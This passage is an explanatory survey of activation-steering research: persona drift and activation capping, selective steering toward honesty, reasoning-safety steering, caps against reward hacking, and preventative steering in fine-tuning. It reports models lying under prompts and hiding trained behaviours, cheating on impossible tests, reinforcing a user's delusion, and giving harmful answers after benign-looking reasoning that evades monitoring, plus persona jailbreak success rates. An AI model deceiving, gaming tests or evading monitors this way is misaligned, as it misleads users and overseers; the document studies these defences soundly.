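A model can also leave the Assistant character gradually, without a jailbreak, which *The Assistant Axis* calls persona drift. To study it, the researchers had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each simulated user had 100 conversations with each model under study in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They averaged the activations over each reply and projected the average onto the axis.

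Coding conversations stayed near the Assistant end throughout, and writing conversations mostly did too. Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models toward the role-playing end, regardless of which model played the user. In Llama, philosophical discussions had the largest effect.

To find out which messages moved the model along the Assistant Axis, the team converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fitted a linear model to predict the next reply's position on the axis. The message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant.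 It moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded descriptions of its inner experience, or asked it to write in a specific voice.

These figures make "drift" a slightly misleading word, because it suggests that each reply starts from where the last one ended. The position might instead depend only on the latest message and chance. If the message explains 65% of the variation in position, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5 because people tend to stay on a topic, then the latest message would explain only about 12% of the variation in the change between turns, close to the measured figure. The gradual slide in the averages would come from users' messages becoming more personal or more insistent. The data can't show whether this explanation is right, because each message also depends on what the model wrote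 before it.

One conversation supports the idea that the model's position on the axis depends on the latest message. In the first message, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and the projection started low. It fell further when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough ordinary questions, the projection returned to the Assistant's normal range. Qwen had consistently given unethical information until then, but it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns.

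The finding that coding conversations are stable may not extend to longer work. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions in which a model carries out many steps of a programming job, which resemble current uses of AI more closely than a 15-turn chat does. It found persona drift across 23 models from ten organisations, though the strength of the drift varied greatly between models. Compaction, which shortens the record of a long session, didn't reliably reset it. *ContextEcho* measures behaviour, mainly a model's tone and how it describes itself, so its models may have drifted in ways that the axis doesn't capture.

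### Angels, demons and harmful answers

A model can leave the Assistant character harmlessly, for example by playing a pirate for a child, so the team tested whether a reply's position on the axis predicts harm on the next turn. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack.

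Position on the axis after the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers on the second, between 0.39 and 0.52 in magnitude, so it accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it sometimes did. For example, the demon persona gave harmful answers more often than the angel, although both lie at a similar distance from the Assistant.

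A floor on the projection would make these two characters more like the Assistant without changing what distinguishes the angel from the demon. For example, suppose the axis is v = (0.6, 0.8), the angel's activation is (2.2, −0.4) and the demon's is (−1, 2). Both have a projection of 1, so they differ only in the direction perpendicular to v. A floor of 4, the Assistant's projection in this example, adds (1.8, 2.4) to each and gives (4, 2) and (0.8, 4.4). The distance between the two activations is 4 both before and after.

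Choosing a benevolent character would not reliably solve this. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) steered the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 toward various personas and found the highest attack success rate, 60.0%, with a prosocial one. The rate was 25.6% with a narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic persona and 28.8% with a neutral one. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, had an overall rate of 9.3% and showed no such clear pattern, so the result may be specific to DeepSeek-R1. Still, it suggests that a persona's apparent goodness is a poor guide to how safe a steered model will be.

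### Where to set the floor

Adding the axis at every token reduces harmful answers but risks damaging the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* gives this as its reason for using activation capping. Capping applies the floor described in the first section to the projection onto the axis.

The team found that they had to apply the edit at several layers at once for it to be useful. A likely reason is that each layer adds its own output to the residual stream. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the edit raises a projection from 3 to 4. The next layer still receives the rest of the activation and the earlier tokens, which may contain plenty of evidence that the model is playing a criminal. If that layer's output lowers the projection by 1.5, the projection falls to 2.5, and a second edit is needed to restore it to 4.

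There is a separate axis for every layer, so an operator must choose a threshold and a band of layers. To set possible thresholds, the team pooled the projections of 912,000 responses from the earlier role-play and default answers. They then tried four percentiles of this distribution with bands of different widths and depths:

| | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 80 |
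| Widths tried, in layers | 4, 8, 16 | 8, 16, 24 |
| Spacing between the centres of the bands | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| Percentiles tried | 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th | 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th |
| Chosen layers | 46 to 53 | 56 to 71 |
| Chosen percentile | 25th | 25th |

For each setting, they measured how much harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks fell and how much scores on four tests of ability changed. A threshold at the 25th percentile gave the best trade-offs. This threshold is also close to the average projection of the default Assistant's responses, so it can be read as the Assistant's typical value.

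If the floor is near the Assistant's average, many ordinary activations will fall a little below it and be pushed up slightly. Capping therefore probably makes small edits even during normal answers, although Anthropic describes it as intervening only when activations leave the normal range. The threshold also depends on the language of the calibration data. A threshold set on English data would raise Qwen's average default state in all 30 other languages that researchers tested.

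### What capping achieved

With the chosen settings, *The Assistant Axis* reports a fall of nearly 60% in harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks, with no loss of overall performance on the ability tests. Anthropic's own account puts the fall at roughly 50%. The four tests were:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following precise instructions
- MMLU Pro, from which the team took 1,400 questions on general knowledge
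- GSM8K, from which they took 1,000 problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence, which they included because they suspected that capping might weaken such skills

This is a much better trade-off than the clamp achieved on Phi-3 Mini, where the strongest setting nearly halved the MMLU score. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Phi-3 Mini is far smaller.

The 60% reduction is relative. Without steering, the attacks succeed 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates between 26% and 35%, many times the rate for the same questions without a persona. Capping makes these attacks less reliable, but an attacker who can try several prompts would probably still succeed.

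The researchers also replayed whole conversations with capping switched on. In one of the original conversations, a user talked to Qwen about whether AI systems are conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but the user insisted that there was something more, the projection onto the Assistant Axis fell, and Qwen started to agree. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real," and went on to call the user a pioneer. With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way, didn't reinforce the delusion and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour.

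The replay used the same user messages, although the user had written the later ones in response to the uncapped model. In one respect this makes the test harder, because the user becomes more and more convinced regardless of what the capped model writes. But the replay can't show how the conversation would have gone if the user had replied to more careful answers.

### How far the results can be trusted

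The team chose the layers and the threshold using the same jailbreaks and ability tests on which they reported results. They then checked the chosen setting on a few case-study conversations, which don't provide a second measurement of the attack success rate. With 1,100 jailbreaks, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so chance can explain little of the fall in harmful answers. The larger concern is that the setting may suit this one collection of persona prompts. The results don't show how well capping works against jailbreaks that don't use a persona, or against attackers who know about the floor and look for personas that stay above it.

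The ability test results are more susceptible to chance. Some settings slightly improved the scores, but an IFEval score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the best of many settings will often look a little better than it is. The selection also used the sum of the changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

Another experiment suggests that the exact direction matters. When the team capped along the first component of persona space instead of the Assistant Axis, harmful answers fell less in both models, even though the two directions are similar. In Qwen, the best results also came at a different percentile, the 1st. The team ran this experiment with different software, which by itself lowered the ability scores by 2% to 3%, so one can't precisely compare how much capping along each direction reduces ability.

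All three models have open weights, which the method requires, and none was a frontier model when the team studied them. They are dense models, which use every weight to process each token, while many newer models use only some of their weights. Only Qwen was trained to reason at length before answering, and the team switched off its thinking mode. A reasoning model might leave the Assistant character in its reasoning and return to it in its answer, or do the reverse, and an axis built from answers alone might not detect this.

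The team also warns that the Assistant probably doesn't correspond to a single direction, and that some aspects of the character may be in the weights without appearing in the activations. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which parts of a language model, if any, could count as minds. They capped Qwen only while it wrote its own replies. The replies stayed near the Assistant end of the axis, but during the user's turns the axis seemed to track the user instead. If so, capping every token, as Lu's team did, may also alter how the model represents the user. Capping only the model's replies would avoid that risk, though the effect on jailbreaks might differ.

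### Uses since the original study

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) adapts the rule to a different reference, a direction for coherent English. It keeps a steered model close to this direction by setting a floor on the cosine between the activation and the direction. Unlike the projection, the cosine doesn't depend on the activation's length, so a long activation can't meet the floor while pointing mostly elsewhere. To set the threshold, the paper compares activations from when the model describes a concept in coherent English with those from when it acts the concept out, and takes the midpoint between the tails of the two distributions. An operator therefore doesn't need to search for the value that gives the best benchmark scores.

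Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a public research demo, lets visitors chat with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a capped version side by side, either freely or in prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud. The demo is still some distance from a commercial product, and Lu's team lists making such edits practical in production as an open challenge.

Methods that only read activations are further along in deployment. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, probes are already part of the deployed safeguards around frontier models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems in which a probe first screens for misuse and a language model then examines the cases the probe flags. A false alarm from the probe leads to a second check, whereas a badly placed floor changes the model's answer.

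## Correcting only the states that stray: honesty, reasoning safety and reward hacking

The floor on the Assistant Axis changes an activation only when its projection is too low. Three studies from 2026 apply the same idea to the narrower problems of lying, harmful reasoning and cheating on tests. In each, the researchers compare an activation with a reference and correct it only if it is on the wrong side.

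Correcting only the states that stray is meant to disturb the model less than adding a vector to every token. Whether it does depends largely on how often ordinary text triggers the correction. Suppose a model processes 1,000 tokens, 50 of which stray. Adding a vector of length 3 to every token moves the activations by a total of 3,000. Correcting only the 50 stray tokens, by an average of 5 each, moves them by 250. But if 600 tokens fall on the wrong side of the threshold, correcting them at the same average also moves the activations by 3,000, and each edited token moves further than it would under addition. This may happen when a threshold chosen to separate honest answers from lies is applied to other text, such as algebra.

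### Two corrections toward honesty

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested two selective rules on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to distinguish the average activations of honest replies from those of dishonest ones. The classifier's weights give the direction v, which on Llama is close to the difference of means (an average cosine of 0.94). The threshold m is the point at which the classifier is undecided, so it doesn't require a separate search.

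Both rules leave a token alone if its projection p is at least m. Below m, they work as follows:

Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP): replace p with s = μ₊ + α σ₊

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP): replace p with p + 2α(m − p)

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest replies' projections, and α sets the strength. The table shows the rules applied to three tokens, with m = 4 and s = 7.

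| Projection before | Addition of 3 | Floor at 4 | StTP | StMP, α = 1 | StMP, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 3.9 | 6.9 | 4 | 7 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

StTP moves every stray token to the same target, so a token just below the threshold moves a long way while one just above it doesn't move at all. StMP makes the correction proportional to the token's distance from the threshold. At α = 1 it reflects the token across the threshold, and higher values move the token further past it.

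High strengths worked best for honesty. StMP used α = 4, which puts a stray token seven times as far above the threshold as it had been below. StTP used α = 36, which sets the target 36 standard deviations (σ₊) above the honest mean. σ₊ measures the spread of averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens do, so this target is less extreme than it sounds. Still, neither rule simply returns a stray token to a typical honest state.

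### Malicious prompts as a stand-in for misalignment

To compare the rules, Herbster and colleagues used a system prompt that tells the model to misbehave. In each honesty scenario, the prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. The prompt ends by telling the model either to be truthful or to dodge the question, and the two versions are otherwise identical. An answer that leaves out the mistake counts as dishonest. A second set of prompts tells the model to be dismissive toward people in distress, and the desired trait there is compassion.

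The researchers used 50 scenarios to find each direction, then tested honesty on 112 others and compassion on 40. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. The table gives the results on Llama. The MMLU columns show accuracy under the same steering; the unsteered model's accuracy is 82.2%.

| | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
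|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Malicious prompt, addition | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Malicious prompt, StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| Malicious prompt, StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

All three methods recovered much of the lost honesty and most of the lost compassion. StMP reduced ability the least but also restored the least honesty and compassion, so part of its advantage may come from steering more weakly overall.

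Unexpectedly, StTP reduced MMLU accuracy under honesty steering more than plain addition did, by about 16 points compared with 13. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the threshold. On Llama, activations on neutral text, including MMLU questions, fall around or below the honesty boundary, so StTP moves many of them to its distant target. StMP has the same boundary but barely moves activations close to it. The problem did not appear on Qwen, where StTP lost no more than about 0.6 points under honesty steering.

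The best evidence for selective correction comes from toxicity, a behaviour not used to develop the rules. Prompting Llama to insult people lowered its score for non-toxic replies to 19.6. Addition raised the score to 85.0, StTP to 83.1 and StMP to 79.0. A separate test measured how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary requests over the unsteered model's, so 50% means no loss. With addition, at the strength used to reduce toxicity, the steered model won only 6% of the time. StTP stayed between 44% and 51% at every strength, and StMP between 49% and 53%. The two tests steered different layers (26 and 29), so they didn't test exactly the same edit, but the gap in win rates between addition and the other two methods is too large for that to matter much.

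Addition also did worse in long conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under addition but stayed stable under StMP. Checking each token takes almost no time. Generation speed on Llama differed by about 1% between the steered and unsteered models, which is within measurement noise.

It is less clear how closely a malicious prompt resembles real misalignment. When the researchers steered only the reply tokens and not the prompt tokens, Llama's honesty score reached just 38 to 42, depending on the method. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing how the model processed the instruction to deceive. A model that is dishonest because of its training has no such instruction for steering to weaken.

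### Honesty in other settings

Herbster and colleagues then applied the same honesty direction in four settings it was not built for. One was MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Llama's share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with StTP, 77.1% with addition and 75.5% with StMP. Qwen's three results were also close, at 76.0% to 78.8%, so selective correction did not make the models noticeably more honest than addition did.

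In the game Among Us, impostors win by lying to the crewmates. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The researchers left addition out of this test because a less capable impostor would also lose more games. They say the two selective rules cause no measurable capability loss, but StTP had lowered this same model's MMLU score by 16 points. StMP's 80% is therefore better evidence of induced honesty than StTP's 95%.

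In the other two settings, the misbehaviour comes from the weights. AuditBench consists of models that developers have trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. An AI agent then tries to discover the behaviour. With StTP or StMP as a tool, the agent succeeded 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty steering. The new tool used both a new steering rule and new examples for finding the direction. Without a test of plain addition along the new direction, we can't tell which change helped.

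The last setting is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. After training on risky financial advice, Llama gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time, up from zero, and its MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the honesty direction from the original model still raised the MASK score to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP, well above the original 56.3%. Misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively. Steering toward honesty corrects only part of the problem because a model can openly recommend something harmful.

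### Harm in the reasoning and harm in the answer

In reasoning models, harm can appear in the written reasoning as well as in the answer. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored both parts for 15 such models on 41,000 prompts. Two language models rated each part from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, such as privacy, child safety and medical misinformation, and a score of 4 or more on any principle counted as unsafe.

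They distinguish two kinds of mismatch. In a leak, the model works through harmful details and then refuses. In an escape, the reasoning seems harmless but the answer is harmful. For example, one model treated a request for recipes from the video game *Half-Life 2* as harmless world-building, then gave instructions for real explosives. For every model, the reasoning was rated slightly more harmful than the answer on average. Serious leaks occurred on less than 1% of prompts for 13 of the 15 models.

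To reduce both kinds of harm, Li and colleagues built a safe and an unsafe prototype, or centroid, for each principle. The unsafe prototype is the average activation over prompts that had led to a violation. For the safe one, they showed the same model an explanation of what was wrong, had it try again, and kept the attempts that the judges rated fully safe. The direction v_k for principle k runs from the unsafe prototype to the safe one. It switches on only if the activation h is nearer the unsafe prototype:

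h_new = h + α × (sum of v_k over the principles whose unsafe prototype is nearer)

Suppose the unsafe prototype is (1, 1) and the safe one is (4, 5), which gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 3) is 2 away from the unsafe prototype and about 3.6 from the safe one, so the direction switches on. The activation (3, 4) is about 3.6 from the unsafe prototype and 1.4 from the safe one, so the direction stays off. An activation is nearer to the unsafe prototype when it lies on that side of the halfway line between the two, so the trigger is a threshold on the projection, as in StTP, here at 3.9. Unlike in StTP, the size of the correction doesn't depend on how far the activation has strayed. α is a multiple of the activation's length, so at the chosen value of 2 each active direction adds a vector twice as long as the activation.

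The method makes this check once per prompt. It averages the last layer's activations over eight prompt tokens and applies the correction before the model starts to write. If the edit works as the paper describes, later tokens cannot attend to it, because no layer follows the last one. The edit can directly affect only the first token, and any change in the reasoning must follow from that token.

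Li and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 held-out prompts and on 2,000 from new sources. The table gives the number of unsafe cases before and after steering.

| | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| Held-out prompts: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| Held-out prompts: MiMo-7B | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
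| New sources: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| New sources: DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| New sources: MiMo-7B | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Every count fell, including on the new sources, which is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to familiar prompts. But on MiMo and the smallest model, the reasoning improved much more than the answers. After steering, MiMo gave 161 unsafe answers to the held-out prompts but produced unsafe reasoning on only 54, so at least 107 of the unsafe answers followed reasoning that the judges considered acceptable. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would miss these escapes.

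Steering lowered average accuracy on three ability tests by 1.8 points on the 7B DeepSeek model, 5.7 on the 1.5B one and 8.6 on MiMo. In the safety tests, the models always chose the most likely next token, so a prompt that triggered no correction would get the same answer with steering as without. If the ability tests used the same setting, MiMo's fall on GSM8K from 70.7% to 57.4% means that at least an eighth of these school mathematics problems triggered a correction.

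How the researchers built the prototypes may explain why. They took both averages from the prompt, and only the safe runs included an explanation of the earlier violation. An ordinary prompt has no such explanation, so it could be closer to the unsafe prototype even when it is harmless.

A small experiment supports choosing among the directions. On the 1.5B model, switching on all 20 directions for every prompt reduced the number of unsafe cases from 12 in 20 to 11, while the selective rule reduced it to 3. On the 7B model, the number fell from 16 to 11 with all the directions and to 8 with the selective rule, a difference of only three prompts. Repeating the correction over the first eight generated tokens gave the 7B model its best safety score, but some of the text was repetitive or off topic, and the judge had rated it safe because it contained nothing harmful.

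### Caps and floors against reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. A coding model might return the expected outputs for the inputs in a test file instead of writing a program that works. Meek and colleagues studied this in Qwen3.5-27B with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. No correct program can pass them, so a model that passes has cheated. The original tasks, with working tests, show whether steering harms legitimate work.

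The researchers capped the projection of the model's internal states onto the hack direction, which contrasts deciding to cheat with declining to. The cap removes spikes in the projection, which they had noticed tend to come before the model writes a cheating edit. The projection's maximum over the preceding tokens also predicted such an edit better than its average did.

Their other reference comes from a model specification, a written set of rules for how a model should behave. This one has nine rules, including one to report impossible tests instead of gaming them. When the rules were in the prompt, the model often cited them in its reasoning. To get a specification direction, the researchers took the average activation over these citations and subtracted the average over the rest of the reasoning. They first removed labels such as "ARH1" so that the direction would not merely represent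 the label.

The steered model doesn't have the rules in its prompt, so nothing there leads it to cite them. The specification direction therefore needs a floor to supply what is missing, since a cap would have no excess to remove.

To set the thresholds, the researchers plotted the projections of different kinds of reasoning. For the cap, they looked for values that separated hacking from declining and other reasoning. For the floor, they looked for values that separated citations from everything else. They then tried several values, since a lower cap or a higher floor edits more tokens and has a stronger effect. They steered only the reasoning tokens, at layer 35 of 64, the layer that had best distinguished hacking from declining in eight validation runs. The table shows some of the results, each from 30 tasks attempted twice. The optimised vectors come from gradient descent toward sentences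 such as "I should not cheat here."

| | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Hack direction, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Hack direction, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Hack direction, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Hack direction, addition of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Optimised vector, addition of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
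| Specification direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Specification direction, addition of 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Specification in the prompt, no steering | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The caps clearly reduced cheating, and those on the hack direction did so without an obvious loss of ability. The floors were less effective. The highest still left a hacking rate of 10% and did not raise the share of honest submissions.

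Plain addition did at least as well as the threshold rules. With 60 runs per setting, the 90% confidence interval around a solve rate of 75% is 65% to 83%, so most differences in the last column could be due to chance. Meek and colleagues report that capping disturbs the activations less than addition does, but the smaller disturbance did not measurably improve ability in these tests.

The same pattern appeared outside programming. On 309 writing and other natural-language requests with an exploitable grading rule, the unsteered model cheated 42% of the time, and 4% of its answers were empty, cut off or stuck in a loop. A cap along an optimised vector lowered cheating to 18% but raised the share of these broken answers to 8%. Addition along a similar vector did better, with 12% cheating and 6% broken answers. The researchers had to adapt part of the method to the new domain by retraining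 these vectors on more suitable sentences and using 91 other requests to choose new strengths.

Putting the rules in the prompt worked as well as most of the steering, and it is simpler. The researchers argue that a prompt is more fragile. When they added one sentence from the "task owner" telling the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, most of the benefit disappeared. They did not test the steered models this way. Results with malicious prompts in the honesty study suggest that steering can partly resist such an instruction, but that study involved a different model and behaviour.

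*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) also compares always subtracting a hack direction with subtracting it only when a warning score is high. It presents steering as a way to probe the model, not as a complete remedy.

### Whether selection pays

The three methods differ in more than what they are meant to prevent.

| | StTP and StMP | Multi-principle steering | Caps and floors |
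|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Boundary between honest and dishonest replies, plus a target for StTP | Safe and unsafe prototypes for 20 principles | Threshold on a hack or specification direction |
| Trigger | Projection below the boundary | Activation nearer the unsafe prototype | Projection above the cap or below the floor |
| Timing | Every token, including the prompt | Once per prompt | Every reasoning token |
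| Strength | To a set target, or in proportion to the gap | Fixed for each active direction | Just enough to reach the threshold |
| Cost in ability | 0 to 16 points on MMLU, on Llama | 2 to 9 points on average over three tests | No clear loss for caps on the hack direction |

Only the honesty study gives strong evidence that selective correction preserves more ability than addition, and even there StTP was an exception. Results from other methods are also mixed, and a well-chosen vector applied everywhere can preserve more ability than a badly calibrated selective one. In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a safety vector to reasoning models on every request, along with a prompt that asks for responsible answers. On Qwen3-4B, this lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 44.3% to 12.9%, though the prompt alone lowered it to 16.9%. They report almost no loss in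 mathematics or science. In their tests, Alpha-steer, a method designed to adapt its steering to the input, cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on a mathematics benchmark from 92.2% to 65.8%.

Where selection helps, it may be because it edits the right tokens or just because it edits fewer. Two papers steer only some tokens without needing to detect stray states. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random share of tokens and adjusts that share to balance the strength of the effect against fluency. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found, across four models and five tasks, that steering for a short stretch, even a single token, often preserved more ability than steering throughout, with a similar effect on behaviour.

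*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) separates the two explanations by fixing the share of tokens that a method may steer, so that methods differ only in which tokens they pick. One of its rules steers the tokens least aligned with the desired direction, and another also takes into account how the text has gone so far. The honesty and reward-hacking studies had no comparable control, such as correcting an equal number of tokens chosen at random.

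## Keeping a reference in place during fine-tuning

Every reference described so far comes from one version of a model. Developers often fine-tune that version later to add a skill or a style, and anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights. Fine-tuning can shift the model's activations relative to a stored direction that still represents the trait, or it can rotate the direction that represents the trait, so that the stored copy is no longer accurate. Both differ from persona drift within a conversation, which happens without any change to the weights.

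### Shift and rotation

The two averages used earlier to illustrate the difference of means, (5, 7) and (2, 3), can represent a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The direction between them, (0.6, 0.8), is then the refusal direction. The table shows two changes that fine-tuning could make.

| | Harmful average | Harmless average | Projection of the harmful average onto the old direction | Cosine of the new direction with the old one |
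|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (5, 7) | (2, 3) | 8.6 | 1 |
| Shift | (2, 3) | (−1, −1) | 3.6 | 1 |
| Rotation | (9, 4) | (2, 3) | 8.6 | 0.71 |

After the shift, harmful requests have the activation that harmless ones used to have, so the model may stop refusing them. The stored direction is still correct, and adding 5 times that direction would undo the change. After the rotation, the projection looks normal, but the stored direction is 45 degrees away from the one that now separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

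Researchers measure a shift by running the old and new models on the same texts and comparing the projections onto the stored direction. They measure rotation by repeating the extraction on the new model and computing the cosine between the stored direction and the new one. As the table shows, either change can occur without affecting the measure used for the other.

A cosine below 1 doesn't prove rotation, because the extracted direction also depends on the examples used. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recomputed refusal directions from resampled prompts. The cosines mostly stayed above 0.9 but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. In such layers, sampling alone could produce a cosine like the one in the table. Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning should remove some of this noise.

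The shift in activations that fine-tuning produces can cause a good deal of misbehaviour. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on identical prompts, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added three times this average to the original model's activations, without changing its weights. The model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested, most of which had nothing to do with code.

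### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor and control character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. As Lambert explains, the procedure is automatic and starts from nothing more than a description of the trait in words. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, give the steps:

1. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, once under a prompt that tells it to show the trait and once under a prompt that tells it to do the opposite.
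2. A second model judges the answers, and the researchers keep only those that fit.
3. The model under study processes both sets, and the researchers compute the difference of means over all the answer tokens at each layer.

The result is one vector per layer. For steering, researchers pick the layer where the vector has the strongest effect.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and used the vector for "evil" to study the effect. In one training example, the answer to a question about helping people become more open-minded is to gaslight and isolate them. After fine-tuning, a judge scored the model's answers at 91.7 out of 100 for evil, and the projection of the model's activations onto the evil vector had risen by 5.7. The trait and the rise in projection appeared together in this run, but when the researchers changed how they trained the model, the change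 in projection became a poor indicator of the trait.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, is activation addition during training. The developer adds the unwanted trait's vector, multiplied by a strength ε, throughout fine-tuning and stops afterwards.

Adding a trait's vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose the model best predicts the malicious training answers when its projection onto the vector is 5, and its own projection is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they add the missing 4, and the change remains after training. If steering adds the 4 instead, the weights don't need to change. If steering adds 6, the total of 7 is too high, so training lowers the model's own projection from 1 to −1, and it remains below its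 starting value once the developer removes the vector.

Measurements by Grant and colleagues fit this account. The vector lowered the loss on the malicious answers most at ε = 0.75. At ε = 2, the strength used in their main experiments, it raised the loss, and the training signal pushed the projection onto the evil vector down instead of up. They compared the result with inoculation prompting, which puts instructions to behave badly in the training prompts and leaves them out afterwards.

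| Fine-tuning on malicious answers | Change in projection onto the evil vector | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +5.7 | 91.7 |
| With inoculation prompts | +2.2 | 31.6 |
| With preventative steering | −7.0 | 33.3 |

The models trained with the two defences gave almost equally evil answers, but their projections were very different. Someone who checked only the projection would conclude that preventative steering had made the model less evil than the original, although its answers still scored a third of the way up the evil scale.

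The choice of vector matters. Steering with a random vector of the same length left the evil score at 98% of its undefended level, and steering with a sycophancy vector left it at 95%, so an arbitrary signal that is present in training and absent afterwards is not enough. In another test, the researchers edited the gradient, which training uses to compute each change to the weights, instead of steering. When they forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to push the projection down, the evil score after one pass through the data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they only deleted that component, the score was still 89.6, so training can evidently teach the trait without any direct push along the vector that represents it.

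### What preventative steering gives up

The advantage of preventative steering over steering a finished model is clearest in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, by Chen and Arditi (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Learning new facts makes a model more likely to make up facts, perhaps because true statements it has never seen and false statements are both text it was previously unlikely to produce.

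Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. When Chen and Arditi steered the finished model enough to bring hallucination back to its original level, accuracy fell to 37%. Preventative steering reached the same level of hallucination with 79% accuracy and hardly changed the MMLU score, which steering the finished model reduced substantially. Subtracting the vector after training seems to suppress much of the new knowledge along with the hallucination, while preventative steering lets the model learn most of the facts without hallucinating more.

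Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering while training on harmless medical answers, as a developer might when unsure whether a dataset is clean. MMLU accuracy barely changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell to nearly zero.

Steering can cause losses that MMLU doesn't measure, though. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious training answers in capital letters to give the model a harmless habit to learn from the same data. The model's output was 99.4% capitals after ordinary fine-tuning, but 50.8% after fine-tuning with preventative steering at ε = 2. Strengths of 3 or more removed nearly all the evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. Developers who use preventative steering should therefore test whether the model still learns what they want to teach it.

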